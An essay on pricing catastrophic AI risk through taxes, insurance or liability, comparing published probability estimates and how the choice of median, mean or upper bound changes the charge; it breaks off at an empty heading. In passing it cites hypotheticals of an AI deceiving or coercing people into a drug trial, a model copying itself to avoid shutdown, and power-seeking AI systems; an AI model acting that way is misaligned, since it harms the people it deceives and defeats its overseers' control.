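# Which estimate should a charge on catastrophic AI risk be based on?

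## How would a charge on AI risk work?

A risk charge is a payment that a government sets in advance according to the harm an activity might do. A charge on AI risk would fall on the companies that build the most capable models, and its size would depend on how likely their work is to end in catastrophe, which forecasters usually define as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The payment could be a tax, a compulsory insurance premium or a fee for a government indemnity. In each case, an official has to choose a probability before setting the amount, and published estimates range from far below 1% to above 50%.

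### Why charge before anything has happened?

Courts deal with most dangerous activities after they cause harm. A company that poisons a river pays the people downstream, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. This works only if the company can pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when the harm it causes exceeds what it owns.

A hypothetical example shows how much deterrence this removes. Suppose a developer has assets of $500 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion. The developer can lose only its assets, so its expected payment is $500 million, or 1% of the expected harm. A safety measure that cut the damage from $50 trillion to $5 trillion would not reduce the expected payment, because the damage would still exceed the developer's assets.

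In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The award would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and the company would have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that point. Weil (2024) also points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that an award is worthless if no working legal system remains to enforce it. In that case executives would presumably die along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful whatever the law says. But their own lives are a tiny share of the loss, and a charge is meant to make them take the rest into account.

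Governments cannot credibly promise to withhold relief from disaster victims or to let a critical industry fail, so they already insure AI developers for free. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) uses this as one argument for collecting money from industry before a disaster. Trout concedes that the argument does not cover extinction, because a government could not pay for that either. For the very worst outcomes, the charge cannot compensate anyone, so it can only change what developers do and perhaps raise money for safety research.

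In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposed keeping the courts but changing what they award. Punitive damages would "pull forward" the liability a catastrophe would have created, and courts would award them after a lesser harm with the same causes. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug fails to recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. The system has turned out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, and the world was lucky to find out through a relatively small harm. The developer would pay for the injuries and also for the larger disaster it had risked.

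A follow-up post by Weil, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the share of those damages that goes to each plaintiff:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that no court could compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's own injury, and C_T is all the compensable harm the developer could have expected to cause. E_P and E_A are elasticities. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of that measure over all compensable harms. If deploying the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and extinction is valued at $10,000 trillion (about $1.25 million per person), N is $10 billion. If the elasticities are equal, a patient with $2 million of injuries, out of $100 million in expected compensable harm, would receive 2% of N, or $200 million.

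Trout objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the US Constitution's Due Process Clause, that suitable lesser harms may be hard to find, and that a company might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety work. Trout is promoting a rival scheme, but the last objection looks right to the extent that juries are unpredictable. The damages would also deter developers only if they expect a survivable accident to come before an unsurvivable one.

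The scheme still requires someone to choose a probability, because N contains one. Weil expects juries, with the help of expert witnesses, to pick a figure from the range that a reasonable person could have reached when the company trained or deployed the system. If that range runs from one in a million to one in a thousand, the jury's choice can change the award by a factor of up to a thousand.

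### The forms a charge could take

Economists' standard remedy for harms to outsiders is a corrective, or "Pigouvian", tax. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give the usual rule that the tax should equal the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to other people. They count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies leave out of their decisions about release and scale, but they call its probability inherently speculative. A developer can still pay the tax and go ahead with a training run (the long computation that produces a new model) if it values the run at more than the tax. Leaving that choice to developers works well if the tax is about right, but it is a serious defect if the tax is far too low.

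If the charge is a compulsory insurance premium, insurers set the price. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for requiring insurance against catastrophic AI risks but not routine ones, preferably through a single specialised insurer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, though the company did not fund the article. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, likewise proposes a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI companies. However, Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes private insurers pulling back from AI. Premiums are also limited by what an insurer can pay. An insurer that can pay at most $50 billion will charge only for losses up to that amount, leaving any losses above it unpriced unless the law adds a further charge.

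The government can cover losses above the ceiling and charge an indemnity fee. The United States has done this for nuclear power, with a fee equal to a plant's maximum output times a fixed multiplier. Trout (2024) calls this fee crude. An operator could lower it by building a smaller plant but not by running the plant more carefully. For AI, Trout proposes charging developers for each large training run, using probabilities from a survey of experts. Trout notes that the fee could equally be called a Pigouvian tax. That name is better for extinction risk, because an indemnity against extinction would be worth nothing.

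With tradable permits, the government fixes the total amount of an activity instead of its price. It issues permits for that amount, and the price is set as companies buy and sell them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes such a market to make AI use computing power more efficiently. A market in catastrophic risk would be harder to run, because somebody would have to decide how many units of risk a given training run uses up, which again requires an estimate of the disputed probability.

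As of the end of 2026, no government appears to levy a charge of any of these kinds on catastrophic AI risk. The evidence is mostly American, so this is less certain for other countries. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI revenue, robots and layoffs, but none of the 34 depends on the chance of a catastrophe. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia has approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a federal bill that would tax tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and spend the money on housing, infrastructure and care in case AI causes mass unemployment.

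American lawmakers have turned to tools other than a charge to address catastrophic AI risk. The laws of California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A tax has a procedural advantage over such bills. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major fiscal legislation by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. The president could still veto a tax passed this way.

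### The formula

All of these charges, if they are to track the risk, come down to one multiplication:

charge = incremental probability × value of the harm

A catastrophe that kills 800 million people, valued at the same $1.25 million per death, would be a loss of $1,000 trillion. A developer whose training run raises the chance of this by one in a million should pay $1 billion. A government could easily defend a valuation ten times higher, but the valuation is the same for every developer, and agencies have long experience putting money values on deaths. There is no agreed method for estimating the probability.

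A charge changes behaviour by making the riskier choice more expensive than the safer one, so it has to be based on incremental risk, the risk that a particular developer or training run adds. If five developers each paid for the whole world's risk, the government would collect five times the expected harm, and none of the five could lower its bill much by being careful. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how companies build the technology, and rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. One can doubt that companies will build it well and still accept that their choices affect the risk, which is the reason to charge for incremental risk.

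Published estimates typically give the chance that AI as a whole, from every developer in every country, leads to disaster by some distant date such as 2100. They almost never give the risk added by a single training run. Suppose the total risk is 5% and 500 large training runs contribute equally. Each run would then add about one chance in 10,000, and its charge would be roughly $100 billion. In practice, the runs would not contribute equally. Most of the risk may come from a handful of the most capable systems, in which case a charge based on the average would be too high for nearly every run and too low for the few that create most of the risk.

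Competition makes it even harder to divide the total risk among training runs. If a rival would finish a similar model three months later, cancelling this run barely changes the total, so its developer can argue that the run adds almost no risk. Every other developer can argue the same, yet the total risk is still 5%. A charging authority would need a convention, such as assessing each run as though no other developer would replace it. Choosing one is a policy decision that forecasters cannot make for the authority.

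Weil suggests estimating the increment directly by listing the ways a particular model could cause a catastrophe, testing whether it is capable of each, and judging how likely it would be to take that path if it could. Adding up the expected harm gives a lower bound, since evaluators will not think of every path. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) want third-party assessors to produce such figures so that the government can cap them, for example at less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%, and five such companies about 45%, if the monthly risks are independent. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the ideal regime if it were run well, but they warn that because risk assessment is subjective, the regime would be vulnerable to malice or incompetence among officials.

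Official risk assessments of individual models may come soon. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that federal law require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or deploys one internally. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Stanton mentions no requirement that the assessments contain probabilities, and they could well run to hundreds of pages of prose without one. But each assessment would cover a single model at a single moment, which is what a charge would need, and a legislature could require it to include probabilities. Amodei did not propose a charge. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wants regulation to add to existing liability law without weakening it.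 The prospects in Congress are uncertain. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

### From several estimates to one

Even with a perfect assessment procedure, different assessors would give different answers. This disagreement is distinct from a single assessor's uncertainty. Someone who thinks a model is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 20% risk can sensibly report 10%, and would accept bets on that basis. If one expert is sure that the risk is zero and another is sure that it is 20%, the average is also 10%, but neither expert believes that figure. Economists call uncertainty about the probability itself ambiguity, and disagreement between well-informed people is a common source of it. The spread of answers in a survey shows how much the respondents disagree,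 but not how unsure each of them is.

Suppose five experts assess one training run and put the added chance of catastrophe at 0.5, 1.5, 3, 10 and 35 in a million. The formula for the charge uses a single probability, the base estimate, and there are four main candidates for it.

| Base estimate | How to find it | Chances in a million | Charge, if the harm is worth $1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
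| Median | Take the middle estimate | 3 | $3 billion |
| Mean | Add the five and divide by five | 10 | $10 billion |
| Ambiguity-averse figure | Start at the mean and go a fifth of the way to the highest estimate | 15 | $15 billion |
| Upper bound | Take the highest estimate | 35 | $35 billion |

The upper bound could also be a high percentile, such as the 95th, though this makes much more sense for a survey of thousands than for five people. The ambiguity-averse figure is any base estimate that a stated rule raises above the mean because the experts disagree. If all five experts had said 10, the rule would have added nothing. The "fifth of the way" in the table is arbitrary, and the fraction used in a real scheme would need to be justified.

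A single outlying expert also affects the candidates differently. If the most worried expert's estimate rises from 35 to 70, the mean charge rises to $17 billion and the upper bound doubles. If it falls to 10 instead, the mean charge falls to $5 billion and the upper bound to $10 billion. The median charge stays at $3 billion in both cases.

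## How far apart are the published estimates?

The newest large set of estimates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in past tournaments. Its ninth wave of questions, asked between 19 May and 10 June 2026, covered catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the estimates are 0.08% and 1%.

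Slow progress means AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. Rapid progress means it equals or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute describes the difference in risk as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would go on to kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

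A charging authority that wanted a single figure would have to decide how likely rapid progress is. If it gave rapid progress a 25% chance and treated everything else as slow, the two medians would combine to about 4% by 2100. With a 75% chance they would combine to about 8%. (Averaging medians like this is only a rough guide, and the panel also has a middle scenario.)

The panel's own view of the scenarios is hard to use for this. In 2025 the institute asked members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened, and it reported the answers as the chances of the scenarios. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, objected that the answers may not be probabilities. The objection seems right, because a member who is certain that progress will land on the border between two scenarios might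 still predict an even split of the panel.

Medians also don't show the spread of answers, and the institute's summary gives only medians for catastrophe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the panel's earlier work, found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. That split is for all the questions together, and it could be quite different for catastrophe. If it is similar, a survey that records only each expert's best guess misses about half of the uncertainty.

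### Researchers and tournament forecasters

An older survey, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, reached 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

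The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. About 66 people, the top 5%, answered 70% or more, and they contribute at least 3.5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean. At least another 5% answered zero or very close to it. The question had no deadline, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next twenty years and others of the next thousand.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, took much more of its participants' time. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of them experts on AI, worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and competed for prizes for reasoning that helped others forecast well. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives a median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 of 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. Extinction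 here includes a fall in the population to below 5,000.

The tournament and LEAP's ninth wave used nearly the same definition of catastrophe, so their medians can share a table.

| Who answered | Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | None | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | None | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
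| LEAP experts, 2026 | Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI experts of 2022 gave a higher figure for 2100 than the LEAP experts did, even when the LEAP experts assumed rapid progress. This is weak evidence that experts have become less worried, because the two panels had different members and the earlier one was small.

Individual answers within each group differ far more than the groups' medians do. Some forecasters in the tournament put the chance of extinction at exactly zero. Among the superforecasters who gave a positive figure for 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' estimates fell between one in a thousand and near certainty, but a couple were far lower. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' estimates spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

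Much of this range makes little difference to a charge. If a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, the expected cost is $1,000 at a total risk of one in a trillion and $1 billion at one in a million. Either sum is trivial when divided among all the world's AI developers. At a total risk of 10%, the expected cost is $100 trillion. An authority can therefore ignore most of the disagreement among people who think the risk is tiny, but not the disagreement between them and the people who are worried.

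### Debate and track records

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two sides would converge if they talked for long enough, and described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

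At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said even these small changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the groups failed to converge, because each could summarise the other's case well. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap does not indicate how common each view is, but it does show how persistent the disagreement can be.

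The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap. A government that put off its charge until the experts agreed would probably wait well past 2030.

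Part of the dispute is about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. These thousand-year estimates are close, but they are of limited use to an authority that has to charge for a training run next spring.

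The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. Probably only a disaster, or several decades without one, would decide between these starting points.

Another way to choose between the estimates would be to compare the forecasters' track records. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance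 by then and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

This is weaker evidence for the experts, who were also more worried about extinction, than it seems. It rests on four questions that are all about how fast AI improves, so a forecaster who was wrong about one was likely to be wrong about the others. On all 38 questions, which also covered energy, climate and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's members beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute found no meaningful correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their view of the risk by 2100.

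The errors about AI also matter because the superforecasters' estimate depends on whether they expect artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour. In a survey after the tournament, those who replied gave a median extinction risk of 0.225% by 2100. Their median rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. By their reasoning, someone who now considers that arrival nearly certain should use a figure closer to 1%. A large gap would still remain. The sceptics in the structured debate already expected very powerful AI this century, and their estimate stayed near 0.1%.

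Forecasters who are worried about AI have a mixed record too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts that 421 people made for AI Digest, mostly after seeing the survey on social media or in a newsletter. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts for several benchmarks were good. They expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the actual figure was 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion, and they overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem. Being able to predict next year's test scores may not make someone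 better at predicting whether AI will kill people.

Nobody can reward a forecaster today for being right about 2100, so as a substitute for accuracy the institute also scored the tournament's participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. The top fifth of the AI experts on this measure, only five people, had a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters did well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, and as Hadshar points out, they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Cutting a charge by three-quarters on this basis would be rash.

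### How much depends on the question

Some of the most alarming recent figures concern a much smaller event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 participants included risk managers at large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert estimated the likelihood of harm only for risks within their expertise.

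The experts in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest mean was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, which is about 60 times the 0.35% that the tournament's AI experts gave for the same year. But the Delphi study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths.

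LEAP's ninth wave included a question closer to the Delphi threshold, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031, not far from the Delphi figures. The comparison is loose because the death threshold is much lower than in the Delphi study, but most of the sixtyfold gap seems to come from how the studies define the event. The superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, higher than the experts did, although in the tournament they had been far less worried than experts about the largest disasters.

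Whoever sets a charge must therefore pair each probability with the harm it was estimated for. A 21.5% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $21.5 billion, while a 0.35% chance of losing $1,000 trillion is an expected loss of $3.5 trillion, more than 160 times as much. Multiplying the Delphi study's 21.5% by the tournament's $1,000 trillion would give $215 trillion, a figure no expert in either study has endorsed.

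Adding up the 24 risks would also be wrong. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one risk would turn catastrophic, and the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to estimate the risks a second time, assuming that companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, which the other surveys mostly did not do. The mean for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the mean for competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%. A charge is supposed to reward precautions, so an estimate of how much they help is more useful to the authority than another estimate of the total risk. However, the experts may have imagined quite different precautions,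 because the researchers kept their description brief to avoid steering the answers.

Even one person's estimate can vary with the event being estimated. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, but the chance of AI systems seeking power and doing more than $1 trillion of damage by then at about 14%. Carlsmith got the second figure by multiplying the chances of four steps: that people can affordably build powerful AI systems that plan and act (65%), that they have strong incentives to do so (80%), that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive (40%), and that some of the unsafe ones seek power and do that much damage (65%).

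The deadline affects the estimates just as much. Moving it from 2030 to 2100 multiplied the tournament experts' median estimate for catastrophe by 34 and the superforecasters' by more than 200. An authority charging for this year's training runs would need to decide how much of the risk in, say, 2070 it can fairly attribute to those runs.

Even the words "caused by AI" can be interpreted differently. Some LEAP members wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others regarded nuclear war and pandemics as large risks in their own right. Two forecasters with identical expectations about the future could report different AI risks if they disagree about whether to count, for example, a nuclear war that AI helped a government start but that the government might have started anyway.

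The most striking effect of wording comes from the tournament's survey of the public. When the institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, the median answers were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it showed them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, which made the AI estimate about 600,000 times lower than before.

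The examples may have affected the answers as much as the format did. People who see several tiny probabilities may take them as a hint about what sort of answer to give, just as people who see a percentage scale may think that 1% is the smallest sensible answer. Experts and superforecasters should be less suggestible, since many of them had settled views or long practice with probabilities, but the tournament did not test them in this way. Even an effect a thousandth as large would change a charge by a factor of 600. The problem is greatest for incremental risk, because one training run may well add a risk of a few in a million, which an assessor who thinks in whole percentages could hardly express.

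Estimates also depend on who turns up to answer. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience the question from the 2023 survey of researchers, adding the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median was about 50% before the event and about 70% after it, compared with 5% among the researchers.

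The added assumption and the multiple-choice format, in which four of the seven options were above 40%, probably both raised the answers. People who attend a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone are also not a random sample. The talk changed newcomers' estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. An authority that polled citizens to set its charge would have to be very careful about what those citizens read or heard beforehand.

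### Figures from prominent people

News reports usually quote individuals' estimates. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collected several of them in September 2026. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped found modern AI, said 10% to 20% in August. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, gives no number but thinks doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites a 20% estimate that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave in 2023.

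Some of the estimates are for extinction, and others also cover the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which people might survive. Few of the estimates come with a date by which the outcome would happen.

The public list probably leans towards high numbers, because people who find the idea far-fetched are often unwilling to put a number on it. One exception is David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of such risks, who gave 0.00002% by 2070 when pressed in 2021. More than a tenth of the tournament's superforecasters were more sceptical than that. Among longer-range estimates, Hadshar lists 10% by 2120 from the philosopher Toby Ord and 0.0005% by the same year from a writer named Fodor. That is a 20,000-fold difference, although Ord's figure covers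 any destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Some critics take this as a reason to keep these numbers out of policy. A more specific problem with basing a charge on individual figures is that nobody chose these people to represent anyone, and several of them run companies that would pay the charge. A chief executive who knew that a public estimate could add billions to the company's bill would presumably stop giving one.

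### What language models answer

AI models' estimates are much closer together than these. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the researcher survey's question, five times at each available setting for how long the model reasons before answering. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times as large as that of the models' answers.

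The models' answers probably shouldn't be counted as the views of 241 more experts. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which include the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Their developers also trained them in how to discuss sensitive subjects. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. If so, adding them to a survey would count some of the same human opinions twice and make experts look far more united than they are.

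Kauk found that the typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, but the maximum setting raised the upper end of the models' stated ranges by 2.7 percentage points. More capable models might give higher estimates because they have some information about their own abilities, but it could equally be because they have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk. Until someone can tell these explanations apart, the charge should give no weight to the models' answers. The companies that train the models would also pay the charge, and they could lower it by training the models to give smaller numbers.

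## How much does the choice change the charge?

Suppose a developer is about to start a training run that accounts for one part in 100,000 of the total risk from AI. Human extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, and at $1 million per life that is a loss of $8,200 trillion. The formula for the charge becomes

charge = total risk × 1/100,000 × $8,200 trillion

or simply the total risk multiplied by $82 billion. For the total risk, the example uses the 2023 survey of AI researchers, as Kauk reports it.

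| Base estimate | Total risk | Charge for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | $4.1 billion |
| Mean | 16.2% | $13.3 billion |
| Ambiguity-averse figure | 27% | $22.1 billion |
| Upper bound (95th percentile) | 70% | $57.4 billion |

The population and the survey answers are real, but the value per life, the run's share of the risk, and the fifth-of-the-way rule behind the third row are invented. The survey also asked about permanent disempowerment, which many people might survive, and the example prices that outcome as if everyone had died.

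The charge is proportional to both invented inputs. Doubling the value of a life doubles the charge in every row, and cutting the run's share to one in a million divides it by ten. Neither change affects the ratios between the rows. On these survey answers, the mean charge is always 3.2 times the median charge, and the upper-bound charge is 14 times the median.

Changing the survey can affect the charge more than changing the base estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means at least about 820 million deaths, so the matching harm is at least $820 trillion. At 2%, the charge for the same run is $164 million, one twenty-fifth of the researchers' median charge, mostly because the harm is ten times smaller.

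### How the gaps grow with disagreement

If everyone gave the same estimate, all four base estimates would be equal. The language models that Kauk questioned gave fairly similar estimates, so the choice matters little in their case. The charge would be $8.2 billion based on their median, $8.4 billion based on their mean and $13.0 billion based on their 95th percentile.

People who disagree about small probabilities often differ by a factor, and not by a fixed number of percentage points. One says 0.1%, another 1% and a third 10%. A lognormal distribution is a simple model of this pattern. The natural logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and about two-thirds of the estimates lie within a factor of exp(σ) of the median. The gaps are then

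mean / median = exp(σ²/2)

95th percentile / median = exp(1.645σ)

The number 1.645 appears because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. The mean is higher than the median because an estimate ten times the median raises the mean much more than an estimate one tenth of the median lowers it.

| Typical spread around the median | σ | Mean / median | 95th percentile / median |
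|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Factor of 5 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 14 |
| Factor of 10 | 2.3 | 14 | 44 |
| Factor of 27 | 3.3 | 230 | 230 |
| Factor of 100 | 4.6 | 40,000 | 1,950 |

The researchers' ratios of 3.2 and 14 are close to the row for a factor of 5. The match holds only for the upper half of their answers, because some researchers answered zero, which a lognormal distribution doesn't include.

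Assessors who estimated the added risk of a single run directly might well disagree more than this. When the median is 5%, no estimate can be more than 20 times the median, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The $4.1 billion charge is based on a median added risk of one in two million, which estimates could exceed by a much larger factor. If the assessors' typical spread were a factor of 10, the charge would be $4.1 billion based on the median, $58 billion based on the mean and $181 billion based on the 95th percentile.

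The mean depends on the square of σ, so it overtakes the 95th percentile once the typical spread passes a factor of about 27. Suppose the median estimate of the total risk is one in a million and the typical spread is a factor of 100. The formula puts the mean at 4%, but it includes impossible probabilities above 1. Capping those at 1 lowers the mean to about 0.35%, which is still above the 95th percentile of about 0.2%. For the training run in the example, the median charge is $82,000, the upper-bound charge is $160 million and the mean charge is $290 million. A government that chose the 95th percentile to be cautious would collect less than one that used the mean.

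In that case, more than a third of the mean comes from the one respondent in 740 who is certain of catastrophe. A survey of 100 people would include no such respondent about seven times out of eight. If it did include one, that person would add a percentage point to the mean and $820 million to the charge. Disagreement this wide does occur. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave estimates of the probability of extinction by 2030 that spanned ten orders of magnitude, about what one would expect from 30 people with a typical spread of a few hundredfold.

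Opinion can also split into two camps, which a lognormal curve describes badly. In the structured debate reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the final medians were 0.12% for sceptics and 20% for concerned experts, which would make the charge $98 million or $16.4 billion. If a panel had 11 sceptics and 10 concerned experts, and each gave their own camp's figure, the median charge would be $98 million. Replacing one sceptic with a concerned expert would raise the median to $16.4 billion, but the mean only from $7.9 billion to $8.6 billion. When a panel is almost evenly divided and the charge follows the median, whoever appoints the last member effectively chooses between the two charges.

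### Putting a value on the harm

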